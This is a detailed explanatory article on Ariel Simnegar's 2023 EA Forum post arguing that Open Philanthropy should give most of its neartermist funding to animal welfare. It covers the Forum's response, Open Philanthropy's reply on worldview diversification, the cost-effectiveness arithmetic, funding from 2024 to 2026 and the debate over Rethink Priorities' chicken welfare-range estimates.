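# Ariel Simnegar's 2023 post on animal welfare funding: its reception on the EA Forum and Open Philanthropy's reply

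## The 2023 post and how the EA Forum received it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that gives away money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They debate mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a website where members post essays and vote and comment on each other's. Aaron Gertler announced the grantmaker's name change there in November 2025.

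On 19 November 2023, Ariel Simnegar published *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* on the EA Forum. He did not work for Open Philanthropy or professionally on animal welfare. On his Forum profile, he describes himself as a managing partner at a quantitative crypto hedge fund. Before that, he "earned to give" as a trading analyst, taking well-paid work so he could donate from his earnings. The essay became one of the Forum's highest-scoring posts of the year. Emily Oehlsen replied in the comments for Open Philanthropy, giving reasons for moving slowly but leaving the main question open.

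### The proposal

Simnegar uses "neartermist" for grants meant to help humans or animals now or soon, rather than in the long-run future, as work on the risks of advanced AI is meant to do. He analysed Open Philanthropy's grants, in a code notebook he put online, and found that an average of 17% of its neartermist funding each year had gone to animals. He wanted that share to rise over several years until it approached a majority. If Open Philanthropy disagreed, he wanted it to explain its moral views in public, and he closed with three questions about them.

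Simnegar proposed a slow schedule because he accepted that a sudden large increase in funding would sharply lower the marginal cost-effectiveness of animal grants, meaning the good done by the next dollar rather than by the average dollar so far. But he thought there was room for more funding. He quoted Amanda Hungerford, a program officer on Open Philanthropy's farm animal team, who had said that the team was turning down projects that could probably do a lot of good. He also pointed to proposals for much larger animal projects, and argued that even if those did a tenth as much good per dollar as past chicken campaigns, they would still be more cost-effective than the human alternatives.

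To show that his proposal was not eccentric, Simnegar cited a 2019 survey in which leaders in the movement were asked what share of the community's resources each cause should get over the next five years. On average, they gave 10.7% to global health, 9.3% to farm animals and 3.5% to wild animals. These were the only neartermist causes listed, so animals received 12.8 of the 23.5 percentage points given to neartermist causes, or about 54%.

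Simnegar expected Open Philanthropy to worry about giving most of a budget to a controversial cause, so he cited a precedent. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, it had given most of its long-term funding to reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, although thoughtful people doubted that the risk was real. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had also written that going "all-in" on animals would wreck the organisation's chances of influencing other philanthropists. Simnegar deferred to him on that, but replied that giving animals a majority of one part of the budget was far from going all-in. When a commenter objected that farm animals are a much more niche concern than AI, Simnegar admitted that his analogy was crude.

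In an earlier comment on the Forum, Simnegar had given the same 17% figure and the same multiple, and promised a full post within a few months. He guessed in that comment that the key decision-makers at Open Philanthropy were not impartial between species. In the post, he wrote more cautiously that he did not know their views.

### How the 1,000x multiple is built

The proposal relies on Simnegar's claim that campaigns to make companies give up caged eggs had done, on average, on the order of 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health, by how much good they do per dollar. If the next dollar spent on the campaigns did only a tenth as much good as the average one, the multiple would still be 100. Simnegar linked to his sources for the 1,000 figure but did not show the calculation in the text.

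GiveWell's best charities save a child's life for about $5,000, so if the child lives another fifty years, each year costs about $100. For chickens, Simnegar cited a 2019 estimate by Saulius Šimčikas of how many years of chicken life corporate campaigns affect per dollar. Šimčikas counted all the cage-free and broiler pledges that charities won worldwide from 2005 to the end of 2018. He estimated that the campaigns affected 9.6 to 120 chicken-years per dollar, with a median of 41. At the median, the $100 that buys one year of human life would affect about 4,100 years of chicken life.

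The last ingredient is a rate of exchange between the species. Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had partly funded for this work, estimated the "welfare range" of various animals, meaning the distance between the best and worst states a species can experience, relative to humans. Its median for chickens was 0.332, or about a third. This gives:

41 chicken-years per dollar × $100 × 0.332 ≈ 1,360

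As it stands, this is too generous to the campaigns because it treats each year "affected" as a year saved, when a hen outside a cage still lives on a farm. Correcting it requires a figure for how much better her life becomes, which neither Šimčikas's estimate nor the welfare range provides.

Hamish McDoodles, a commenter, asked, "why isn't the '1000x' calculation actually spelled out?", since it seemed to be the key claim of the piece. He then did the calculation himself in the comments. He assumed that cages halve a hen's welfare, a number he called totally made-up, and that future campaigns would work as well as past ones, which he thought implausible. Halving 1,360 gives about 680, and McDoodles reported 700. He put the uncertainty range at a tenth to 10,000 times the value of human charities, and concluded that Rethink's research might not show anything useful about how the two kinds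 of charity compare.

Simnegar replied that most plausible choices for the made-up numbers lead to a multiple of the same order of magnitude, and cited an analysis by Vasco Grilo that arrived at about 1,700. He said he had not committed to one calculation because the uncertainty was very large and a precise figure might mislead. He also said that people can dispute any set of assumptions, and he wanted readers to focus on how hard the conclusion is to avoid. McDoodles, who had not known of the other calculations, said they made the case much stronger.

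Grilo's and McDoodles's results support the post's 1,000x figure less than the exchange in the comments suggests. The post's footnote for that figure cited Grilo's analysis, and Simnegar told Grilo in another comment that most of what mattered in the essay restated Grilo's work. The two results agree largely because they share their most doubtful input, Rethink's median estimate of 0.332 for the chicken welfare range. Rethink's 5th percentile for that range is 0.002. Using it in McDoodles's calculation, with everything else unchanged, lowers the multiple from about 700 to about 4. By comparison, using the low end of Šimčikas's interval lowers it only to about 160.

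Simnegar correctly pointed out a mistake in how McDoodles calculated his range. McDoodles had multiplied the low ends of his inputs to get the low end of the result, a method he acknowledged was incorrect. Simnegar compared the inputs to a bridge's three spokes, each with a 5% chance of breaking in a given year. If the bridge falls only when all three break, its chance of falling is about 0.01%. Similarly, several independent inputs will rarely all be at their low ends at once, so the true range is narrower than the one McDoodles gave. Simnegar first overstated how much narrower, then corrected himself after running a short simulation. The correction does not resolve the single-input problem described above, in which one input alone can cause most of the error.

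Another commenter found a flaw with the opposite effect. Counting a saved year of human life as one full human welfare range treats it as equal to lifting someone from the worst possible state to the best possible one for a year. An ordinary year of life is surely worth less than that, and if so the calculation undervalues the hens. This commenter recommended starting instead from a 2023 model by Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities. Duffy had found that cage-free campaigns avert over ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity GiveWell recommends, under almost any attitude to risk. A multiple of at least ten is a much safer claim than 1,000, and it would support a good part of what Simnegar was asking for.

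McDoodles also raised the indirect effects of helping people out of poverty, such as faster innovation and growth, which might bring benefits for centuries. He doubted that helping chickens would have comparable effects. Simnegar thought the side effects of global health work on animals were probably larger than these benefits, but said he had no idea what the net effect was.

### Votes and year-end lists

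The Forum scores posts in "karma", the weighted sum of a post's votes, with downvotes subtracted. Votes from members with more karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote, as several commenters on Simnegar's post said they had. A high score therefore shows that a post did well with the people who vote, especially established members, but it doesn't show how many people supported or opposed it.

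In 2024 the post had 490 points and 125 comments. By April 2025 it had 525 points and 126 comments, which made it the fifth-highest-scoring post of 2023. Only one essay from the same month scored higher, a retrospective on ten years of earning to give, and the third-highest had 311 points. In January 2024 a compilation of the year's highlights from the EA Newsletter listed the post among further links on animal welfare, below the featured items.

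The closest thing to a count of users who valued the post comes from a year-end exercise in which the Forum invited users to look back over what they had read in 2023 and mark posts as "most valuable". Twenty-eight people marked Simnegar's, which tied it for first place with an essay by Peter Wildeford on the ideas he most wanted to protect in effective altruism. The next post had 24. The organiser warned against reading much into the results. Few people had taken part, and probably not very carefully. The page sorted posts by each user's own votes and then by karma, which favoured high-scoring posts. People also tend to remember recent posts better, which would have helped Simnegar's, published in late November.

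The organiser tried to correct for popularity with a second list, of posts that karma had underrated, ranked by the number of marks divided by the karma score to the power of 1.5. Simnegar's post came eleventh, which is surprisingly high for one of the highest-scoring posts of the year. Wildeford's post had the same 28 marks but a higher karma score, and came much lower. It seems that the people who liked Simnegar's post liked it a lot, though 28 people is a small sample.

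### What the comments supported

Simnegar had asked for an explanation as well as for money, so a vote for the post could mean several things, and the comments are a better guide to what readers thought.

The request for an explanation had the widest support. One reader wanted Open Philanthropy to set out its views regardless of what it ended up doing with its budget. Another thought this would be nice but said such write-ups take a lot of work, and staff might reasonably have better things to do. Someone replied that the few judgments that determine how much each cause gets deserved that work more than any other reasoning.

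Many Forum users also supported more funding for animals, though some deliberately stopped short of saying that animals should get most of the money. MathiasKB agreed with Simnegar's claim "if you replace most with more". He thought effective altruists give to global health partly because it feels good, and urged readers to act on the post with their own donations. He had put a significant part of his own savings into a new animal organisation that might not have started without him.

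The most telling comment of this kind came from Bob Fischer, who had led the Rethink Priorities work on which the 1,000x depends and so had as much reason as anyone to accept the figure in full. Fischer agreed that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but took no position on whether they should get a majority. He was unsure how fast returns would fall. Some human causes can absorb very large sums, because an extra dollar in cash to a poor household does about as much good as the dollar before it, but returns on animal spending might drop off steeply. Fischer wrote that Simnegar could be right that animal spending would still have higher returns, but he had not looked into it and did not know whether there were good ways to spend another $100 million on animals at that point. This is the weakest part of the case for a majority, because the multiple describes past campaigns,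 while the proposal was about money that nobody had yet found a use for.

In his 2024 follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (AW is animal welfare, GH global health), Simnegar emphasised that most of the critical comments still favoured spending the next dollar on animals. One of his examples was Carl Shulman, a researcher who rejected Rethink's method but liked animal work because so few people fund it. Another was McDoodles, who had proposed comparing neuron counts instead and at first thought that this put chickens slightly behind humans. After another commenter corrected his division, McDoodles agreed that animal charities still came out about ten times ahead. Simnegar quoted him accurately, but McDoodles had immediately added that the Rethink analyses were far from conclusive and that it would be "silly" to base huge funding decisions on them alone, so he accepted the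 case for animals at the margin but not for giving them the majority of the funding.

Other commenters backed the whole proposal. One had been writing almost the same post, and thought that making the case convincingly might have been the most important thing they ever did. Another agreed because they could not see why their cat should feel only a tenth as much pain as they did.

A commenter called Gage objected that farm reforms and meat substitutes mostly change which animals will exist, or how many, and seldom improve the life of an animal that would have existed anyway. On a strict "person-affecting" view of ethics, where an act is good only if it benefits some particular individual, such work might have no value. Dustin Crummett replied that most people with person-affecting views still think it wrong to create miserable lives. He added that a version strict enough to dismiss farm animals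 would also give no reason against pushing a button that creates a trillion people in permanent torment. Simnegar thought that Gage had found a coherent way to rank humans first, but doubted that Open Philanthropy held this view. Grilo also doubted it, because the organisation spent heavily on the far future, which strict person-affecting views also discount.

An employee of a global health charity that Open Philanthropy funds, who disclosed that connection, praised the post and then raised a much more radical argument than Simnegar's. Saving human lives might add to the suffering in the world because people eat factory-farmed animals, so the employee asked whether Open Philanthropy should stop funding global health altogether. One reply was that people in the countries where GiveWell's charities work still eat few animal products. Grilo agreed for the present, but expected the problem to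 grow over the next few decades.

A reader who strongly supported the post still wanted the movement to keep some of its work on poverty, because it attracts newcomers and produces results that anyone can see. Some of that work depended on Open Philanthropy, which had described in a newsletter that autumn its plan to give $300 million to GiveWell's recommended charities from 2023 through 2025. GiveWell itself could survive without that money, as another commenter observed, but the charities it recommends would have less to spend.

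The worry about appearances went beyond recruitment. One commenter, a vegan who thought animals badly neglected, feared that effective altruism would look strange if it worked only on things that most people consider unimportant. The commenter thought a movement less sure of which cause is best might raise more money for all of them, including animals. Someone replied by quoting Simnegar's admission that he had found the movement's "obsession" with animals strange when he first arrived. A stronger focus on animals might have driven him away before he ever wrote the post. The same person nonetheless thought it wrong to hide one's real priorities behind more popular ones, and compared that to the way cults recruit. Another suggested using a survey or an experiment to measure how the public reacts to different splits of the budget. The objection fits Simnegar's proposal only loosely, since he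 wanted a majority of the neartermist budget for animals and would have left the rest, and all of the long-term money, where it was.

### Whose money it is

Marcus, a commenter who had discussed the essay with Simnegar while he was writing it, agreed with its arguments but thought readers should remember that the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna. They had helped set up Open Philanthropy to advise them, and he thought they had the right not to spend more on animals. He would rather see people give their own money than tell others how to give, and warned of "a bunch of people steering and not a lot of people rowing". This was a popular position. Nick Whitaker's *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, published that January, was one of the four posts of 2023 that outscored Simnegar's.

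One commenter argued that many people had given up lucrative careers to work directly on the movement's problems while others supplied the funds, and that this trade entitled the workers to a say in where the money goes. The argument has some moral force, but nobody in the exchange pointed to a promise by Moskovitz or Tuna that would turn it into a claim on their fortune. Simnegar's argument didn't depend on such a promise, because he was trying to persuade the advisers that their own reasoning pointed towards animals, which an outsider can do.

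Grilo's impression was that Moskovitz and Tuna mostly deferred to Open Philanthropy's researchers, in which case the donors' tastes could not explain the 17%. Another commenter, MvK, cited a rule from 2016. For at least half of each program officer's grantmaking, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand the case for each grant and agree with it. For at least 90%, they had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% was at the officer's discretion. Grilo replied that the process was still very opaque, citing a 2022 grant of $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for which the public explanation was a few lines long.

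The old rule does not settle much. By late 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, Alexander Berger was sole chief executive and Karnofsky had moved to work on AI strategy, so one of the two people named in the rule no longer ran the organisation. The rule also covers single grants within a program, whereas Simnegar was asking how much each program should get. Marcus eventually agreed that Moskovitz and Tuna mostly defer to their staff, but added that the couple's views had a great deal to do with who came to lead the organisation.

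## Open Philanthropy's reply and worldview diversification

Simnegar let Open Philanthropy read a draft before he published, and Emily Oehlsen replied in the comments. She ran the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, which included both farm animal grants and near-term grants for people. In her reply, "GHW" means only the human-centred part of that portfolio, and "FAW" means farm animal welfare. The reply has a score of 189 on her Forum profile.

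She agreed that Open Philanthropy had not shared much of its thinking on the question and said it had not focused on comparing the two areas. Each area had its own rough "bar", the minimum good per dollar expected of a grant. Within each area, staff tried to equalise marginal returns, which means shifting money from weaker grants to stronger ones until the last dollar given to each does the same amount of good. Between the areas, they did "something more like worldview diversification". Staff had methods that allowed a direct comparison but had not stress-tested them for that use. They were also unsure whether marginal returns should be equal between animals and people, and planned to think more about it in 2024.

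Simnegar assumes that last point. A 1,000-fold or 10-fold difference in cost-effectiveness is a reason to move money only if a dollar spent on hens and a dollar spent on children can be compared on the same scale.

### One order of magnitude instead of three

Oehlsen also disputed the multiple. Open Philanthropy estimated that the gap in value between the next dollar for animals and the next dollar for people was "within one order of magnitude, not three", and she thought a factor of ten was well inside the margin of error. She gave this as one reason for moving slowly. The estimate depended mostly on three uncertain parameters: moral weights, whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good, and how many chickens or humans the next grant would reach.

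She quantified only part of this. She thought the next farm animal grant would do about a fifth as much good per dollar as Šimčikas's average campaign, because Open Philanthropy had already funded many of the strongest opportunities. That reduces Simnegar's multiplier from 1,000 to 200. "Within one order of magnitude" allows animal grants to be at most 10 times better than human ones, so the other parameters must reduce the multiplier by a further factor of at least 20. That factor would be 200 if the two areas were equally cost-effective, and 2,000 if human grants were ten times better.

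To account for diminishing returns, Simnegar had already cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of animal welfare funding to a tenth, a more pessimistic adjustment than the fifth used in Open Philanthropy's reply. Most of the disagreement therefore came from other assumptions, and much of it from moral weights, for which Open Philanthropy used lower figures than Rethink Priorities.

A higher bar for human-centred grants may explain some of the missing factor. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Open Philanthropy had raised that bar by the time of its 2023 commitment to GiveWell, a month before the reply. The new bar works out at about $48 per year of healthy life, or something equally valuable, while Simnegar's comparison used about $100. If Open Philanthropy's estimate used the $48 figure, the human-centred grants were twice as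 cost-effective as he assumed, and the unexplained factor falls from 20 to about 10. Oehlsen did not say which figure the estimate used.

To make the 1,000 concrete, she wrote that it implied trading one year of human life for 0.85 chicken-years moved from pre-reform to post-reform farm conditions. She did not show her working, but a reconstruction comes close. A fifth of Šimčikas's median of 41 chicken-years per dollar is 8.2, so the $100 that buys a year of human life would improve 820 chicken-years. If those are worth 1,000 human life-years, one human life-year is worth 0.82 chicken-years. Without the reduction to a fifth, it is worth about 4.

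If she did calculate it this way, the figure is unfair to Simnegar, because it combines the number of hens that the next dollar would reach with a multiple he had claimed for the average dollar. Dividing both the average number of hens and the multiple by five makes 820 chicken-years worth 200 human life-years, which is still about four chicken-years for each human one. Many people would still find that shocking, but it is five times less extreme than the trade she described. By the same arithmetic, Open Philanthropy's own estimate values a year of human life at between 82 and 8,200 chicken-years of reform.

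### What Oehlsen would commit to

Simnegar thanked her and quoted an old remark by Karnofsky, who had thought it unlikely that the true ratio between humans and chickens would fall in the "precise, narrow range" where the two kinds of grant are about equally good. Open Philanthropy's estimate now put the ratio roughly in that range. Simnegar asked whether the organisation would substantially change its allocation if further research pushed the estimates several orders of magnitude apart. He also asked whether it would publish its moral weights, and pointed out that she had not directly answered the three questions at the end of his post.

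In her second comment, Oehlsen said she expected the allocation to change if Open Philanthropy became confident that it should equalise returns between the areas and found large differences. Even then, the change would not be immediate, because program staff needed plenty of notice. She would not give precise numbers because they were very uncertain and she didn't want people to read too much into them. She said more might come out later but did not promise a date or any particular content.

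In her third comment, she replied to a reader who thought Open Philanthropy should be spending significant money on research into moral weights if so much depended on them. She said Open Philanthropy had funded some of Rethink's work and done its own, and might fund more in 2024. She had no time for further replies, but promised to cross-post any relevant research to the Forum.

### The case for separate budgets

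The approach she described goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Worldview Diversification*. He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, mixing facts, moral values and views about how to handle uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving. In his first example, about chickens, he estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, the dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. A year of human life cost about $100, so anyone who valued human and hen life equally should think the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as extending human lives. For someone who valued humans 10 to 100 times as much as chickens, the multiple would be 100 to 1,000, and for someone who thought chickens didn't matter, it would be zero.

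One response is to pick the most convincing worldview and give it all the funding. Karnofsky took this seriously, because a foundation has less to fear from a failed bet than an investor who might go bankrupt. But he found several worldviews plausible enough that more careful thought might favour any of them. He also expected returns to fall quickly, and his rough intuition was that ten times the money for causes like farm animals would do only twice the good.

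With those numbers, spreading money around can do more good than concentrating it. Suppose a given sum does one unit of good in each of nine worldviews and five units in a tenth. Spending that sum on each of the ten does 14 units of good, compared with 10 if all the money goes to the best one. Concentrating does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and this threshold is lower with fewer than ten worldviews.

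This is why the size of the gap mattered so much in the exchange with Simnegar. Karnofsky conceded that if one worldview offered opportunities orders of magnitude better, that would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The argument from expected value still supports the existing split if the gap is a factor of two or three, but gives it little support if the gap is a factor of 1,000.

Karnofsky also made an argument that does not need a common scale. People with different values, not yet knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets the money will spend some of it on each person's favourite cause, until returns fall off. Judged by their own values, the rich person would give up at most half the good they could have done, and the others would gain far more. The deal guarantees something for both animals and people, but it doesn't set the amounts. Karnofsky admitted that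 Open Philanthropy had no detailed framework for setting them.

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy suggested treating worldviews as agents that bargain with each other, with more money going to those with outstanding opportunities "by their own lights". Under this approach, Simnegar could also have argued for a larger animal budget without estimating what a hen is worth in human terms, because 41 chicken-years per dollar would count as an extraordinary opportunity under a worldview that cares about hens.

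Sempere (2023) argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets also lead to inconsistency. Every funding decision implies limits on how much one kind of good is worth relative to another. In Sempere's example, a funder who prefers 10 "greens" to 2 "reds", and 3 reds to 5 greens, must value a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. If the opportunities change the next year but the budgets don't, the implied limits change even though nobody has changed their mind. For instance, if the next dollar spent on hens used to improve 41 chicken-years and now improves 8.2, a funder who leaves both budgets alone goes from passing up 4,100 chicken-years for each human life-year to passing up 820.

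A defender of separate budgets can reply that no exchange rate exists, so the budgets can't be inconsistent. Alexander Berger, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, had said in an interview that the internal logic of many causes can be compelling but "a little bit totalizing", and that one might want to step back from it. That worry is reasonable for farm animals, because a single disputed number can lead to almost the whole budget going to them.

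### The precedent of AI risk

Simnegar had pointed out that if worldview diversification ruled out giving most of a budget to a controversial cause, Open Philanthropy had already broken that rule by giving AI a majority of its long-term budget. He wrote that people who worry about AI often consider it about ten times as pressing as other threats to humanity's survival, and that this had been enough to win it that share. He thought the best animal work beat its rivals by a much larger factor, about 1,000.

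The precedent shows that Open Philanthropy had no general rule against giving one cause a majority of funding when that was controversial, but it is less useful for comparing species. Grants for AI and pandemics aim to prevent the same kind of disaster, so in principle they can be compared by how much each lowers the chance of it. No such shared measure exists for a hen's suffering and a child's life. Karnofsky's essay also treated the reduction of global catastrophic risks as a single worldview, but put farm animals and global poverty in different ones. Giving AI a majority therefore didn't take money from another worldview's budget, as giving animals a majority would.

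How much this matters depends on whether animal welfare and global health belong in the same budget. Simnegar counted them as one neartermist budget, and Oehlsen managed both in one portfolio. If they do belong together, the AI precedent is a problem for Open Philanthropy even on its own estimates, because a tenfold lead for animals would be as large as the lead Simnegar cited for AI.

### Which side was ahead?

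Oehlsen never said whether the gap favoured animals or people. James Özden, another commenter, assumed it favoured animals and asked why Open Philanthropy nevertheless spent roughly six times as much on people. (Simnegar's average of 17% for animals implies a ratio closer to five.) Özden thought the split should be more even despite the uncertainty in the estimates. He suspected omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. He wanted Open Philanthropy to follow its best estimate now and adjust if the estimate changed.

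In his 2024 follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar thought Özden was plausibly right about the direction, since Open Philanthropy could easily have said that global health looked better. Oehlsen's second comment weakly supports this reading. She attributed "the 2 orders of magnitude" to all three of her parameters together, and taking two orders of magnitude off 1,000 leaves animals ahead by a factor of about ten. But she may only have been subtracting "one" from "three" in her earlier phrase.

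Even a small lead for animal welfare could justify a large shift in funding. Suppose an extra dollar did twice as much good for animals as for humans, and Karnofsky's rough estimate held that ten times the money does twice the good. If human grants stayed as good as before, spending on animals would have to rise to about 2.7 times its starting level, from 17% to about 46% of the budget, before the lead disappeared. That share is close to Özden's even split. If returns fell faster than Karnofsky guessed, the right share would be smaller.

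Grilo agreed with Özden's reasoning but pointed out that it assumes marginal returns should be equal across the two areas, which Open Philanthropy had not accepted. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy had been neutral while deciding. In the previous few years it had started six new human-focused areas, including air quality in South Asia and global aid policy, and it would not easily close them. He argued that a funder seriously considering a shift to animals could have put more into working out the right balance first.

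A commenter called David gave the fullest defence of separate budgets on the 2024 post. He thought the budgets existed to discourage comparisons like Simnegar's, because the choice between animals and people depends on worldviews and better data will not settle it. He saw the moral weights implied by Open Philanthropy's spending as a by-product of several people's differing values, not a claim about how intensely chickens feel, so critics could not refute them with better estimates. He also asked why anyone who trusted the calculations would stop at chickens. Grilo had estimated that a project for more humane shrimp slaughter was about 28 times as cost-effective as chicken campaigns, so by the same logic the chicken money should go to shrimp.

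Grilo answered that anyone who funds both areas compares them implicitly, and that an explicit comparison can at least be discussed and improved. He also replied that the argument for putting fellow humans first could favour Moskovitz and Tuna's own family and friends over strangers abroad.

David called Open Philanthropy "perfectly transparent" about its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with Oehlsen's admission that it had not shared much. He was also more certain of its position than she had been. He thought the budgets were meant to discourage a comparison that Open Philanthropy had itself made in 2023, when it was still deciding whether to act on such comparisons. Two years later, it moved much closer to his view.

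### Allocation from 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving do not appear to have published any comparison of farm animal and human-centred grants since the exchange. The posts that Coefficient Giving listed on its blog in autumn 2026 were mostly about AI, biosecurity, health aid and new staff. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Berger announced Oehlsen's promotion to President, with oversight of AI and biosecurity, and Otis Reid took over the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio.

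The closest thing to an answer is Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer that Jeremy Klemin (2025) announced in the December *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*. The organisation now names four worldviews, one of them "Animal-Inclusive". It considers them often incommensurable, with no obvious shared scale for measuring them. It therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. It calls this stance controversial, has no precise formula for the shares, and might choose differently if it came to believe one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

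The explainer mostly supports separate budgets, a question Oehlsen had left open. But it also acknowledges that if animal suffering matters even a little, work against factory farming could seem "vastly more cost-effective" than global health programs. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had given chickens some moral weight and still found the cost-effectiveness of the two to be within a factor of ten. The explainer does not reconcile these statements.

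Berger sounded less certain in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published three months after the newsletter. He wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar would do about the same good in any of its funds. He did not say whether it had tried to do this between animal welfare and causes that help people.

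Within its human-centred work, Coefficient Giving follows the equalising rule closely. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason for choosing GiveWell was to bring the two organisations' funding bars closer together. If the bars differed, Coefficient Giving could do more good "for 'free'" by moving money to whichever organisation had the higher one. Simnegar had made much the same argument about animals. Coefficient Giving can accept the argument for GiveWell and still reject it for animals only because it thinks human and animal welfare may lack a common scale.

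The increase also made the marginal grant for humans less cost-effective. Coefficient Giving halved its bar for these grants, from about one healthy life-year per $50 to one per $100. Unless the bar for farm animal grants also fell, the next dollar for animals looked twice as good relative to the next dollar for humans as it had a few months earlier.

Funding totals for human-centred causes are easier to find than those for animals. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024, and Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Lewis Bollard, who leads the farm animal program, said in a Forum exchange that its budget was below $100 million, but no total for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, so the animal program probably grew too. Even if the GiveWell commitment were the only human-centred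 neartermist funding, the program would have needed at least $205 million to keep animals at 17% of the neartermist total, and more than $1 billion to give them a majority. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, so the 2026 split may not last.

Simnegar could calculate his 17% because Open Philanthropy published a database of its grants. By March 2025, Berger was warning that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out money from other donors. In 2026 a Forum user, Eric Dalva, started a discussion of the $1 billion commitment and learned that Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants on its funds' pages. After someone linked to the explainer on worldview diversification, the next question was whether the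 organisation gave any public details of how it split its money between the worldviews, and nobody in the thread answered it.

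## The dispute over moral weights

Open Philanthropy did not publish its own, lower moral weights, so the public argument was mostly about whether Simnegar was right to trust Rethink Priorities' estimate for chickens.

### How Rethink Priorities reached 0.332

Between May 2021 and October 2022, Rethink Priorities compared humans with 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. Bob Fischer and his colleagues assumed that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, and that the same amount of welfare counts equally in any species. On those assumptions, the comparison depends on how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be.

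Nobody can measure that directly, so the team looked for traits that might vary with it. They started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options, and listed more than 100 traits that might show how developed those functions are. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to earn a reward. They then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.

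The team built several models to turn these findings into welfare ranges. They dropped some, including one that treated all species as equal, because critics could have accused it of favouring animals. They combined the rest by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. They also adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing, and for evidence that some animals experience time faster than humans do. For chickens, this gave a median of 0.332, a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. The median was 0.515 for pigs and 0.031 for shrimp.

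The estimates are reported to three decimal places, but the method is less precise than that. The team scored traits as present or absent, so parental care counts the same in a hen as in a human. The literature review also turned up few findings that an animal lacks a trait, which may push the estimates up. Rethink Priorities called this a good objection and thought it might justify cutting the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. The team also counted missing evidence against the animals, which pushes the estimates down.

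Rethink described its figures as "placeholders". In the comments on *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Fischer said he regretted leading with them. He would rather have stressed that the vertebrates in the study are probably within a factor of ten of humans. Rethink had given that claim only a 65% probability, even assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter.

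### Why a welfare range is not a moral weight

A welfare range compares the intensity of an animal's most intense experiences with a human's at a single moment, so a chicken's range of 0.332 does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. A comparison of whole lives also has to include how long they last. In Rethink's example, an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has one sixteenth the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80 years.

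The value of a cage-free campaign depends on how far it moves a hen within her welfare range. Rethink Priorities illustrated this with made-up numbers. In its example, human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, so the chicken's range is a tenth of the human one. A caged hen is at −2.5, halfway to her worst state, and a cage-free hen is at −1.25, a quarter of the way there. The reform is therefore worth 1.25 units per hen each year. A year of healthy human life is worth 50, so each hen gains the equivalent of 0.025 healthy human years per year. If the chicken's range is 0.332 of the human one instead of a tenth, she gains 0.083. That is half of what McDoodles assumed, and would lower his multiple from about 700 to about 340.

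The term "welfare range" also caused a misunderstanding between Oehlsen and Grilo. Oehlsen wrote that Grilo's analysis "implies a much wider welfare range than the one we use". Grilo had used a single number, 0.332, so he wondered whether she meant that Rethink's uncertainty interval was wider than Open Philanthropy's. But earlier in her reply, Oehlsen had explained the term as the question of whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good. She apparently meant that Grilo's analysis let suffering go much further below neutral than Open Philanthropy's did, though she never confirmed this.

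That assumption can matter a great deal. If the chicken's range is still a tenth of the human one, but the worst state for both species is nine times as bad as the best is good, human welfare runs from −90 to 10 and chicken welfare from −9 to 1. The same reform then moves a hen from −4.5 to −2.25, and a healthy human year is worth 10, so each hen gains 0.225 healthy human years instead of 0.025. (Rethink gives the same 0.225 for a human range of 0 to 100, but those numbers yield 0.0225.) The reform is now worth nine times as much, although the chicken's welfare range, in Rethink's sense, is still a tenth of the human one.

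### Muehlhauser's guesses

Oehlsen said that Open Philanthropy's weights drew partly on past work by Luke Muehlhauser, who had written a long report on consciousness for the organisation in 2017. In 2018, Muehlhauser guessed with 80% confidence that a year of chicken life is worth between 0.00005 and 10 years of human life. The top of that interval is 200,000 times the bottom, compared with 434 times for Rethink's 90% interval.

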